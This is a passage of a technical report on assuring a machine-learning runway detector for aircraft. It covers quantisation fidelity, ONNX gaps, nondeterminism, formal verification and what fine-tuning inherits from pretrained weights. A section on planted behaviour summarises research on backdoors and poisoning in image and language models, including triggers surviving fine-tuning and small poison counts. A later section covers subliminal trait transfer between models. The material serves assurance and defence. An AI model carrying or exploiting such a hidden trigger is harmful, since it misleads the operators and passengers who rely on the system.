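The deployed model often cannot match the trained one exactly on every input, because the two platforms round differently. The report therefore proposes establishing the most important properties directly on the deployed model instead of comparing the two. In theory, this works because mathematical bounds on a model's error on new data usually depend on the type of model and the amount of data, not on how training found the weights. A developer can in principle derive such a bound for a quantised model without proving anything about the quantisation.

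The classical version of these bounds is useless for the runway detector, though. It requires the number of training examples to exceed a measure of the network's complexity, which grows at least as fast as the number of weights, and the team has only 48,000 training photographs for 25 million weights. Testing on the aircraft's processor is more practical. The report warns that such processors are not designed to process large datasets, but a detector that handles 30 frames per second could get through the test photographs in a few minutes.

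Comparing the two models is still worthwhile because it needs no labels and can expose an implementation error that barely changes the average score.

### The Airbus Helicopters and ONERA method

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, turn this comparison into a procedure. They wanted to avoid both repeating every verification step on the deployed model and reverse-engineering the training framework to reproduce its results exactly. Exact reproduction is expensive and applies to only one version of the framework, which changes regularly.

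Their method links the trained model to the deployed one through a model description, which records the operations, connections and weights but omits anything specific to training, such as the loss function. The deployed model includes the implemented network and the hardware and software that execute it. "Semantics preservation" means that the deployed model implements the description and still meets every accuracy requirement the trained model met.

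The researchers define four levels of detail for a description. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | What the specification fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical operations on ideal numbers | Multiply each input by its weight and add the results |
| SL1 | Number format, and what happens when a result does not fit | In 8-bit integers, 127 + 1 exceeds the largest value |
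| SL2 | Order of every elementary operation, and approximations of mathematical functions | Add the nine products of a filter row by row |
| SL3 | Assignment of operations and values to hardware, and rounding | Round once or twice when computing *a* × *b* + *c* |

If the trained and deployed models match at SL3, their outputs are identical bit for bit. Matching them only at a lower level takes less effort but allows larger differences in their outputs, which the accuracy requirements have to account for.

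Suppose a requirement sets a limit *R* on some measure of error, *M*. The developers reserve part of the limit, *g*, for implementation error. They then work out a tolerance, ε, such that:

if *M*(trained) ≤ *R* − *g*, and no output differs by more than ε, then *M*(deployed) ≤ *R*

The calculation is easiest for the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's outputs and the correct answers. For any one input, the deployed model's error cannot exceed the trained model's error plus the difference between the two models. Averaging over all inputs gives:

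mean error (deployed) ≤ mean error (trained) + ε

One of the networks in the study estimates an aircraft's weight in flight. Its mean absolute error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which left 0.017 for error introduced by implementation. The deployed model still meets the requirement if every output stays within 0.017 of the trained model's output.

Two teams can then divide the work. The data scientists test the trained model against the correct answers, with the reserved margin included. The implementation engineers need only the model description, the tolerance and a set of the trained model's outputs.

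Measures that count successes need a different calculation. Suppose the runway detector has to place all four corners within three pixels in at least 96% of the 6,000 test photographs, or 5,760. The trained model succeeds in 5,820, so the deployed model can fail in 60 of those. The team measures the error of the worst corner in each successful photograph. If exactly 60 of those corners are off by more than 2.7 pixels, moving every corner by up to 0.3 pixels cannot make more than 60 photographs fail, so the tolerance is 0.3 pixels. Valot and colleagues use a similar approach for classifiers and object detectors, computing the worst possible score for a range of tolerances.

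### Results for two helicopter networks

The researchers tested the aircraft-weight estimator on 4,288 samples. It takes 20 input values at each of 16 moments and produces one number. They calculated a tolerance for each of eight accuracy measures, three of which appear here. R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the model accounts for.

| Measure | Trained model | Requirement | Tolerance |
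|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | At most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | At most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| R² | 0.841 | At least 0.83 | 0.008 |

The deployed model has to meet all the requirements, so the smallest tolerance, 0.008, applies. A second network, which computes loads on the aircraft, had a tolerance of 0.015 over 2,000 samples. The researchers then tested several number formats, running the 32-bit versions on a T1042, an embedded processor, and the others on an ordinary server.

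| Number format | Largest difference, weight estimator | Result | Largest difference, loads network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, server | 0.0000007 | Pass | 0.0000003 | Pass |
| 32-bit, T1042 | 0.0000007 | Pass | 0.0000007 | Pass |
| FP16 | 0.003 | Pass | 0.002 | Pass |
| BF16 | 0.02 | Fail | 0.01 | Fail |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Pass | 0.002 | Pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Pass | 0.01 | Fail |
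| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | Fail | 0.03 | Fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | Fail | 0.1 | Fail |

FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit floating-point formats, but FP16 has 11 bits of precision and BF16 has 8. The published figures are inconsistent, because two versions of the loads network fail with a difference of 0.01, which is within the tolerance of 0.015.

The 32-bit results are convincing for the samples tested, with differences about 10,000 times smaller than the tolerance. The FP16 results are less certain because the formula for R² uses the trained model's average signed error, 0.017, in which positive and negative errors partly cancel. In the worst case, implementation errors could all add to the model's own errors, so a strict bound has to use the mean absolute error, 0.053. That lowers the tolerance from 0.008 to about 0.003, roughly the difference measured for FP16. The FP16 version may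 well still meet the R² requirement, and developers with labelled test data can check by calculating its R² directly.

The researchers built the network for the embedded processor by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated C code from it. They did this because none of the open-source code generators that they considered supported the LSTM operation, the recurrent layer the weight estimator depends on. They also had to adjust the exported descriptions to suit the code generators. A team that works this way should version the adjusted description and the adjustment scripts along with the original export, because the compiled program comes from the adjusted description.

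The table gives the largest differences found among the samples, but another input could produce a larger one. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest bounding the probability that a difference exceeds the tolerance, which might require inputs chosen for that purpose. They also question whether the test set that IMP-08 prescribes is sufficient, or even appropriate, for checking an implementation.

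The runway team can compare the two models on far more than its test set because the comparison needs no labels. Its recordings contain 10.8 million frames, which a real-time detector could process in 100 hours. If the models' outputs stayed within tolerance of each other in all 2,000 approaches, the earlier formula for trials without a failure would give an upper limit of 0.15% on the share of similar approaches in which they would not. The team could add artificial images with extreme contrast or noise, which may be more likely to reveal values outside the range of the chosen number format.

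### Gaps in the ONNX format

Valot and colleagues wrote their model descriptions in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format that most popular training frameworks can export to. ONNX defines a computational graph, standard data types and a set of built-in operators. An ONNX file contains the weights and identifies the version of the operator set it uses.

ONNX does not yet provide the unambiguous description that EASA and the draft standard call for. Valot and colleagues found that it defines operators mathematically, at level SL0, but sometimes omits critical details. It records number formats without defining what happens when a result falls outside their range, so it does not reach SL1. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematically precise definition of what every valid file computes, and that the standard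 keeps changing. ONNX includes a program that checks whether a file is valid, but only on a best-effort basis, according to its security documentation (ONNX, 2026).

The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is preparing a safety-related profile, a restricted part of ONNX with precise definitions. The group began in 2024 and had not announced a release date for the profile when Roy and colleagues wrote in 2026. Critical Software, a member, says in its announcement *Dependable AI* that the group also includes Airbus, Thales and ONERA.

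*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public code repository that accompanies a 2026 paper, defines a subset of the operators in Why3, a tool for proving properties of programs. Each operator has an abstract mathematical definition and a concrete version that uses C-compatible data structures. The developers prove that the concrete version satisfies the abstract definition, then extract C code from the concrete version. A second paper applies the same method to whole graphs.

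Critical Software proposes using the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. The runway team could run the same photographs through the verified operators and its optimised program. A difference beyond normal rounding would point to an error in the optimised program or a gap in the code that connects the operators.

*TorchLean* (2026) takes a related approach in Lean, a proof assistant. It defines each operation for whichever number type the user chooses, so the same graph can have one exact meaning for real numbers and another for floating-point numbers.

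Until the SONNX profile is available, the team can write a supplement to its ONNX file that defines how each operator in the detector handles image borders, overflow and rounding. The detector probably uses only a dozen or so operators. The environment index should also list the versions of the operator set and the exporter.

### When the same input gives different outputs

Two models are easiest to compare if each always gives the same answer for the same photograph. On parallel hardware, a model's answer may change between runs because the order of additions can vary, as it can during training.

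The number of inputs processed together can also affect the result. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a large language model 1,000 times and received 80 different answers, even though they had told the model always to choose the most probable next word. The answers varied because a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into batches, and its GPU routines split up sums differently for batches of different sizes. When the researchers rewrote the routines so that each request's sums kept the same order in any batch, all 1,000 answers matched. In one speed test, the rewritten routines took about 60% longer than the standard software. The developers of SGLang, an open-source system for serving language models, built on the method later that month and reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

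Changing the hardware can have a similar effect. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the accuracy of a small reasoning model varied by up to 9% depending on the number and type of GPUs and the batch size. They used BF16 arithmetic and, again, no deliberate randomness.

Language models magnify small differences because each word they choose becomes part of the input for the next. The runway detector processes each frame separately, so rounding would usually move a corner by a tiny fraction of a pixel. Rounding could still matter at a threshold. If the display shows the runway only when the detector's confidence is at least 0.5, a change from 0.5000001 to 0.4999999 makes the outline disappear.

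The team also has to test the model as the aircraft will use it. A test server might process 64 photographs at once, while the aircraft processes one frame at a time. The team should therefore record the batch size with each test and run the final comparison on single frames, using the aircraft's processor. If the program is still nondeterministic, the team can repeat each test and apply the tolerance to the largest difference it observes.

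Optimisation can also change how a model responds to hardware faults. An abstract in DATE's *Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, the programme of a 2026 workshop, describes research on radiation-induced faults in GPUs and reconfigurable chips, in which compiler settings and numerical precision affected how often and how seriously a network failed. Two builds with identical outputs in a laboratory may therefore differ in service, which is another reason to keep compiler settings in the baseline.

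### What formal verification can prove

Tests compare outputs on chosen photographs, while formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a region. For example, the statement might be that no corner moves by more than two pixels when the brightness of a particular photograph changes by up to 10%. A program called a solver either proves the statement, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

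A small network shows how this works. It has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and two units that replace negative values with zero:

*y* = max(0, *x* − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

A solver can calculate a range for each unit and then combine the ranges. Each unit lies between 0 and 0.5, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. This range is correct but too wide, since the two units are never positive together. If the solver splits the region at *x* = 0.5, one unit is zero in each half, and the solver finds the true range of 0 to 0.5. Larger networks may need far more splits. In the worst case, the number of splits doubles with every unit that can be either zero or positive.

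Proofs are most useful when a network has a few inputs with a physical meaning. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which described the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft. One property limited the score of an advisory whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. These conditions cover a whole class of encounters that an engineer can describe and a pilot would recognise.

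For images, proofs generally cover small changes to one photograph at a time. Yizhak Elboher and colleagues (2024) examined an Airbus network that classifies objects on runways during taxiing. They checked its robustness to noise, brightness, contrast and some combinations of these, and found it considerably more vulnerable to noise. A brightness change involves a single number, but noise can alter every pixel independently, so the solver must check many more possible images.

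EASA judged in 2024 that formal methods were promising but appeared limited to local evaluations, such as checking small changes to individual images. It suggested using them to find images that make the model fail, so that developers can add these to the training data. Solvers have improved, and their developers compare them every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. Its benchmarks have included an image network with 138 million weights, but again the task was to check small changes to individual images.

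A proof may also apply to a slightly different function from the one in the aircraft. Roy and colleagues point out that solvers often treat a network's numbers as ideal real numbers, while the deployed program rounds them. A solver might prove that a corner moves by at most 1.99 pixels, but rounding could push it past a limit of two. The implementation tolerance could cover this rounding error, but only if it holds throughout the region, which measurements on sample photographs do not establish.

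VNN-LIB is the standard language for putting such questions to solvers. Version 1.0 could describe only one network with one input and one output, so researchers had to merge several networks into a single ONNX file to verify them together, and the file they verified differed from the files in use. Version 2.0 can refer to several networks at once and lets the user state the number format. For the runway detector, engineers could ask whether any image in a region makes the 32-bit and 8-bit versions differ by more than 0.3 pixels. If a solver could answer, they would have a proven tolerance for that region instead of a sampled one, although the detector may be too large for this in practice.

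Roy and colleagues also stress recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions with each verification, which people sometimes omit. The runway team should also archive the query, the solver and the network's hash, so that it knows exactly which model a proof covers.

Even a perfect solver could not prove that the detector works on every daylight approach to a paved runway, because nobody has a formula that separates images of such approaches from all others. The team can prove that the output stays stable around each of its 6,000 test photographs. That proof does not establish whether the photographs represent the approaches that crews will fly, which depends on the data.

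## What fine-tuning carries over from pretrained weights

After fine-tuning, the photographs used to train the downloaded image model can still influence what the runway detector does in the aircraft. How much depends on which layers the team trains, how much data it has, and what the downloaded model learned.

### The older dataset is still an input

A training run takes data, a procedure and starting weights, and it produces new weights. The procedure includes the code, settings, seeds and hardware. For the runway detector there were two runs:

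pretrained weights = *T*(old data, old procedure, random weights)

final weights = *T*(new data, new procedure, pretrained weights)

Putting the first line into the second gives:

final weights = *T*(new data, new procedure, *T*(old data, old procedure, random weights))

The old data is part of this formula even if no one downstream has a copy. The team needs only the result of the inner run, which is the file it downloaded, to repeat the fine-tuning. But it would also need the old data to find the cause of a fault that began in the inner run.

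Pretraining data affects a fine-tuned model only if the final weights depend on the starting weights. The one-weight model described earlier settles near 1.2 from any starting point, but adding a second weight can make the result depend on where training starts. Suppose the output is *w*₁·*x*₁ + *w*₂·*x*₂, where *x*₁ measures painted markings in an image and *x*₂ measures a chain-like pattern. The gradient for *w*₂ is the error multiplied by *x*₂. If no fine-tuning photograph contains the pattern, *x*₂ is always zero, so the gradient is zero and *w*₂ keeps its pretrained value.

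| Starting weights | After fine-tuning | Output without the pattern (*x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0) | Output with it (*x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.2 and 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 1.2 and 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The two models agree on every image without the pattern. If the test photographs lack it as well, testing cannot tell the models apart.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) makes the same argument for linear models of any size. Fine-tuning can change the weights only in directions spanned by the new examples. A linear model of the runway photographs would need 921,600 weights for each output, one per colour value, but 48,000 training photographs span at most 48,000 independent directions. The model would therefore keep what it learned from the old data in at least 873,600 directions.

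Many teams also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This slowly reduces the part left over from the pretrained weights. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay of 0.0005, 30,000 steps shrink that part by about 1.5%.

Something similar happens in deep networks, although they are not linear. Many have units that replace negative values with zero. If such a unit outputs zero for every runway photograph, the gradients for the weights into and out of it are also zero. The unit keeps its old behaviour, and an unusual image could still activate it.

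### Frozen layers and full fine-tuning

Developers often freeze the early layers of a pretrained network, which respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and train only the later ones. Suppose the runway team freezes the first 40 of 50 layers, which hold 8.5 million of the 25 million weights. About a third of the released detector's weights are then bit-identical to the downloaded ones, and the team can confirm this by hashing those layers separately.

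Layers with frozen weights can still change during fine-tuning. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store running averages of the values passing through them. Salman and colleagues froze the weights in their experiments but let these averages change. A team that wants the early layers to stay exactly as supplied has to freeze both.

Frozen layers also limit what the rest of the network can learn. If they produce nearly the same values for a dry runway and a wet one, the later layers have little information to tell the two apart. If they respond strongly to something irrelevant, the later layers receive that signal and may come to depend on it.

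Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but developers usually keep the changes small because large steps would destroy the useful features along with the unwanted ones. In *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows*, Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) trained small object detectors with a step size of 0.0005 for the pretrained layers, a tenth of the step size for the other layers.

### Biases that survive

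Salman and colleagues tested how well an irrelevant association survives fine-tuning. They trained an 18-layer network on versions of ImageNet in which a small yellow square appeared only on photographs of dogs, then fine-tuned the network on other datasets without the square. They then added the square to test images and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

Networks pretrained on images containing the square made more of these errors than networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. The effect was strongest when the researchers trained only the last layer, but it remained when they trained all layers. In other network designs, full fine-tuning left much less of the effect, so the 18-layer network may be an unfavourable case.

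They also looked for associations that ImageNet already contains. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences and CIFAR-10 does not, so the researchers laid a chain-like pattern over CIFAR-10 test images. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was largely unaffected, but the predictions of networks fine-tuned from ImageNet shifted heavily towards one class, even after full fine-tuning. Aircraft on approach often cross an airport's perimeter fence, so the runway team could run a similar test.

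Better fine-tuning data can remove a known bias. When Salman and colleagues spread the yellow square evenly across all classes of the new dataset, full fine-tuning corrected the association, but training only the last layer did not fully correct it. To use this method, the runway team would first have to know what the image model had wrongly learned.

Wang and Russakovsky are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023). They pretrained a 50-layer network to classify faces by gender, then fine-tuned all its layers to recognise 11 other attributes, such as earrings, from 1,024 images each. They measured bias as the difference in false alarms between women and men. The fine-tuned network was no more biased than one that started from less biased weights for seven attributes, but it was more biased for the other four.

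More fine-tuning data reduced the difference. For earrings, the choice of starting weights stopped affecting bias at around 512 images, but for bags under the eyes it took about 4,096. Inherited bias was more likely when the new data contained the same correlation, and when the true feature was harder to learn than the misleading one.

The runway team has 48,000 training photographs, but the total matters less than the number that could correct a particular association. If only 300 show haze, the detector's behaviour in haze may depend on the pretrained weights much as it would if the whole fine-tuning set were small.

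Some inherited associations are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. Photographs of different subjects tend to be taken with different equipment. In a large web collection, for example, football pictures were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A network can therefore learn to use traces of the equipment as a clue to the subject.

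To test this, the researchers compressed ImageNet photographs, varying how closely the compression settings matched the class, and trained a 50-layer network on each version. The stronger the match, the more the compression affected the network's answers. The network also became better at identifying the make of camera, although the researchers had manipulated only the compression.

Most of these tests used the networks' features without fine-tuning, so they do not show how much of the effect would remain in the runway detector. The team can check by comparing error rates between cameras, using the serial numbers in its metadata. In ImageNet experiments, blurring the training images and changing or removing their colours greatly reduced the sensitivity, with little loss of object-recognition accuracy. Blur could reduce accuracy more in a detector that has to place corners within three pixels.

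Another approach is to look inside the trained network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the internal values of a runway network into simpler components that people can interpret. It proposes a minimum requirement for assurance, which is that the network separates content, such as the runway, from style. A component that responded to the make of camera would be a warning sign, whether the network learned it in pretraining or fine-tuning.

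A larger pretrained model is not necessarily safer. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models that link images to text and found that the size and curation of the training data predicted resistance to misleading correlations more reliably than model size did. Downstream teams often know little about how much data a pretrained model was trained on or how that data was curated.

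### Starting from the previous release

The team faces a similar choice when it adds 2,000 snow photographs for its next release. It can fine-tune the downloaded model again on all 62,000 photographs, or save time by starting from the current release's weights.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that warm-starting a network, or continuing to train it from existing weights, can reduce accuracy. They trained networks on half of a dataset until training converged, continued on the whole dataset, and compared them with networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights. Both groups fitted the training data about equally well, but the warm-started networks usually did worse on images they had not seen.

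| 18-layer network | Random start, accuracy | Warm start, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adam (a common training algorithm) | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN), Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Logistic regression, which has a single best solution like the one-weight model, suffered little.

The runway team would probably lose less accuracy from one update. In Ash and Adams's experiments, the gap was smaller when the first round of training had used more of the final data, and the team already has 97% of its final data. Ash and Adams also switched off data augmentation and gradual changes to the step size, which most developers use. But when they added images in batches of 1,000 and warm-started every round, the gap grew as more data arrived. A team that builds each release on the last could therefore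 lose accuracy over many updates without a noticeable drop at any one update.

Larger steps or smaller batches sometimes closed the gap, but training then took about as long as it did from random weights. These networks' final weights had little in common with their initial weights.

Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. It reduces every weight before the next round and adds a little random noise:

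new starting weight = λ × old weight + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

With λ = 0.6, the networks matched the accuracy of those trained from random weights and took much less time to train. The new weights still depend on the old ones, so the method does not simplify their lineage.

Each warm start adds another level to the formula. If 20 releases each start from the one before, the twentieth depends on 20 versions of the dataset, including every wrong label the team has since corrected. Starting each release from the same downloaded weights keeps the history at two levels.

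### Planted behaviour

Unwanted associations can also be planted deliberately. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. EASA lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges for its guidance, and a backdoor in downloaded weights would be an extreme case of such behaviour.

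A checksum can't reveal that a file was compromised before the checksum was made. In *Modelstamp* (2026), Dhekne describes a tool that checks a model file and its software environment before loading, and notes that a model that was malicious when first saved can still pass.

Fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place. Tianyu Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a backdoor in a network for US traffic signs survived retraining on Swedish signs. After retraining, the trigger reduced accuracy on the Swedish signs by 25% on average. In 2020, Keita Kurita and colleagues reported that behaviour planted in pretrained language models could survive fine-tuning for tasks such as spam detection.

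Newer results for images vary widely. *TARE* (2026) tests defences on an 18-layer image network. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the trigger's average success rate to 1.5% for one set of backdoors but only to 36.9% for another. Against another attack, fine-tuning and two other defences failed in all eight runs. The runway team cannot tell which of these cases an unknown backdoor would resemble.

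Published success rates for backdoor defences may also be too high. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on them, found that only about 20% used the standard ImageNet benchmark. Many of the papers relied on smaller, easier datasets and did not test against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

An attacker may need to control very little of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 malicious documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor slowly.

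*Malice in Agentland* (2025) examined language models that act as agents, for example by handling airline customer service requests. Backdoors in the base model survived fine-tuning on clean datasets of up to 5,000 examples.

The figure of 250 documents does not apply to the runway detector, which processes images and has a small fraction of the weights. The finding that a large training set does not necessarily dilute an attack may well apply, though. In Salman and colleagues' work with images, the share of source photographs containing the yellow square likewise had no clear effect on how strongly the fine-tuned network reacted to it.

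A planted behaviour can change form, however. The runway team has replaced the final layer, so a trigger that once produced the label "dog" can no longer do so, but it could still disturb the features that the new layer uses to locate corners. An attacker who did not know about the detector would have trouble predicting the result, so a targeted attack would be harder, but the disturbance could still be dangerous.

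### Traits passed from one model to another

A model can also inherit behaviour from another model's outputs. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The runway team would be doing this if it used its current detector to label some of the 10.8 million recorded frames and trained the next release on those labels.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, came to prefer the same animal, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to it. The effect was reliable only when both models had started from the same weights.

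A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the student has the starting weights, and the teacher differs from them by a small change Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how quickly each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, it moves by:

step = η · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

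where η is the step size. Multiplying by Δ measures how far this step goes in the teacher's direction:

Δ · step = η · |*J*Δ|²

Whatever images or text the student trains on, imitating the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, at worst, neither towards nor away from them. This argument relies on an approximation that fails when the student and teacher start from very different weights.

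Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning over many training steps in a small image network. The network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher network to recognise digits. They then trained a student network, which started from the same initial weights, to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs using only random noise as input.

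Over 100 runs, the student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Removing the part of each training step that happened to help with digits reduced accuracy to 10%, although the student still learned to match the three outputs just as well.

This transfer is stronger when the teacher and student start from the same weights, but it can happen when they don't. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small language models. They counted the students that favoured the animal more than any comparison student did, then measured how much the animal's probability had risen in those students.

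| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a language model that had picked up a preference for cats from numbers made an image generator draw cats more often.

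Most of this evidence concerns language models. Kitkana and Arora showed that the effect can occur in an image network, but theirs had only about 270,000 weights and a far simpler task than finding runways. The effect could still matter to the runway team. If the current detector labels frames for its successor and both started from the same downloaded weights, the successor could inherit the old detector's faults even from frames whose labels look correct. The training record should therefore name the model that produced the labels.

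If the team adds a second network to check the first and fine-tunes both from the same downloaded weights, a flaw in those weights could make both networks fail on the same image, even without distillation.

### Test images the model has already seen

The team can compare its test photographs with its own training photographs, but not with a pretraining collection it does not have. If some of the test photographs were in that collection, the test score may be too high.

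Overlap between pretraining data and test data often has only a small effect on measured accuracy. When Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the image model CLIP in 2021, they searched its 400 million training images for copies of images from 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the largest apparent gain in accuracy on any dataset was 0.6 percentage points.

The numbers for the runway detector could be similar. Suppose 300 of its 6,000 test photographs were in the old collection, and the detector succeeds on 99% of those and 97% of the rest. Its overall score is then 97.1%, only a tenth of a point too high. The old collection probably didn't include corner positions either, so the image model could not have memorised the answers. The error would matter more if the overlap were concentrated in one condition, as it might be if public photographs of runways in snow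 made up most of a small snow test.

Overlap can also involve places or types of object instead of exact images. In *LARD 2.0* (2026), Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues built a public runway dataset of about 110,000 images from flight simulators and virtual globes such as Google Earth. They put roughly half the airports in the training set and the rest in the test set, so that no test runway appeared in training. If a developer started from weights trained on satellite images, those images might include the test airports, and the split would no longer guarantee that the test runways were new to the model.

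In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a new final layer trained on 30 images reached 98.1% accuracy on top of a network pretrained on ImageNet, compared with 69.5% on top of one trained only on aeroplanes and cars. Part of the advantage came from ImageNet's photographs of cats and several kinds of vehicle, which were also the subjects of the new task. This overlap helps if the same objects appear in service, but the score is misleading when a developer uses it to predict performance on objects that are in neither ImageNet nor the new task's data.

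### What a team loses by avoiding pretrained weights

The runway team could avoid all these inherited problems by training from random weights, but the detector might then make more mistakes. If it did, it would not be safer than a fine-tuned one, even with a complete history.

Pretraining helps most when data is scarce or conditions change. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) calls the lack of real-world data a key challenge for runway detectors and notes that developers generally build object detectors from a network trained on a task such as ImageNet. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) found that ImageNet weights improved accuracy on wildlife photographs and shortened training.

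Muralidharan and colleagues studied when the benefit of ImageNet pretraining disappears. They trained detectors of 15 sizes on colour images and tested them on infrared images. Above roughly 100,000 weights in the main part of the network, the benefit tended to grow with size. Below that, it varied unpredictably around zero. When the test images differed from the training images only in camera position, pretraining gave no consistent benefit.

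The runway detector has 25 million weights, well above this threshold. The results also suggest that a comparison on familiar images could underestimate what pretraining contributes in unfamiliar conditions, where the detector is most likely to fail.

Pretraining helps less as the team collects more data. Kaiming He and colleagues reported in 2019 that object detectors trained from random weights could match pretrained ones if trained for longer, even with about 10,000 images, but not with 1,000. Ash and Adams likewise found that pretrained weights often helped on small datasets, while random weights sometimes did better on large ones. The team's 48,000 training photographs might be enough to train from random weights, but they come from only 40 airports and contain many similar frames, so they are less useful than 48,000 unrelated images.

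The team can decide whether to use pretrained weights by training several detectors with them and several without, then comparing the two groups, especially in haze and low sun. Suppose the pretrained detectors fail on 180 of 6,000 test photographs and the others fail on 300. The team would then have to weigh 120 additional failures against a risk it can't quantify. If the two groups performed equally well, the team could avoid that risk without increasing failures.

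Simulated images are one way to make up for missing data, but they introduce associations of their own. Bougacha and colleagues trained a separate detector on images from each of their five sources. The one trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the others. A detector trained on all five sources had the best average performance.

The team could also pretrain its own network on the 10.8 million recorded frames using self-supervised methods, which need no labels. One common approach trains a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) tested this on a large collection of clothing photographs with many wrong labels. After 20 passes of self-supervised training on those photographs, a network did better than one that started from ImageNet weights.

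This would put both training runs in the team's own archive, but the result may not hold for runways. In the wildlife study, pretraining on both ImageNet and a specialised collection of animal photographs did not improve accuracy over ImageNet alone. The study attributes this to ImageNet's greater size and variety. Frames from 2,000 approaches are numerous but repetitive, so weights trained on them could be easy to trace but a worse starting point.

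## Configuration control over weights from a supplier

An avionics company that buys an operating system for an aircraft computer can usually buy a certification package with it, containing requirements, test results and a configuration index. The vendor also tells customers about known problems. The runway team's image model came as a file of weights, a web page and a research paper.

| What the buyer needs | Operating system with a certification package | Downloaded image model |
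|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Part number and configuration index | File name and web address |
| Means of rebuilding it | The vendor keeps the source code and build tools | Training data often unavailable, recipe incomplete |
| Development records | Plans, reviews and test results | A paper, perhaps some scripts |
| Known faults | Open problem reports | User comments, if any |
| Notice of changes | Part of the support contract | None; the owner can replace or delete the file |

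The team can fix the first row by storing the file and its hash. The other rows depend on the supplier.

### What model registries record

Most buyers get such models from Hugging Face. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) copied 63,182 model packages from the site in August 2022, when it was much smaller, and interviewed 12 of its users. Ten mentioned missing details, such as the training data or the licence, and nine had seen models perform differently from their descriptions. Two said they sometimes could not reproduce published results even with the supplier's model, data and hardware settings. The ninth most downloaded model, with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no model card, the page where a supplier describes a model.

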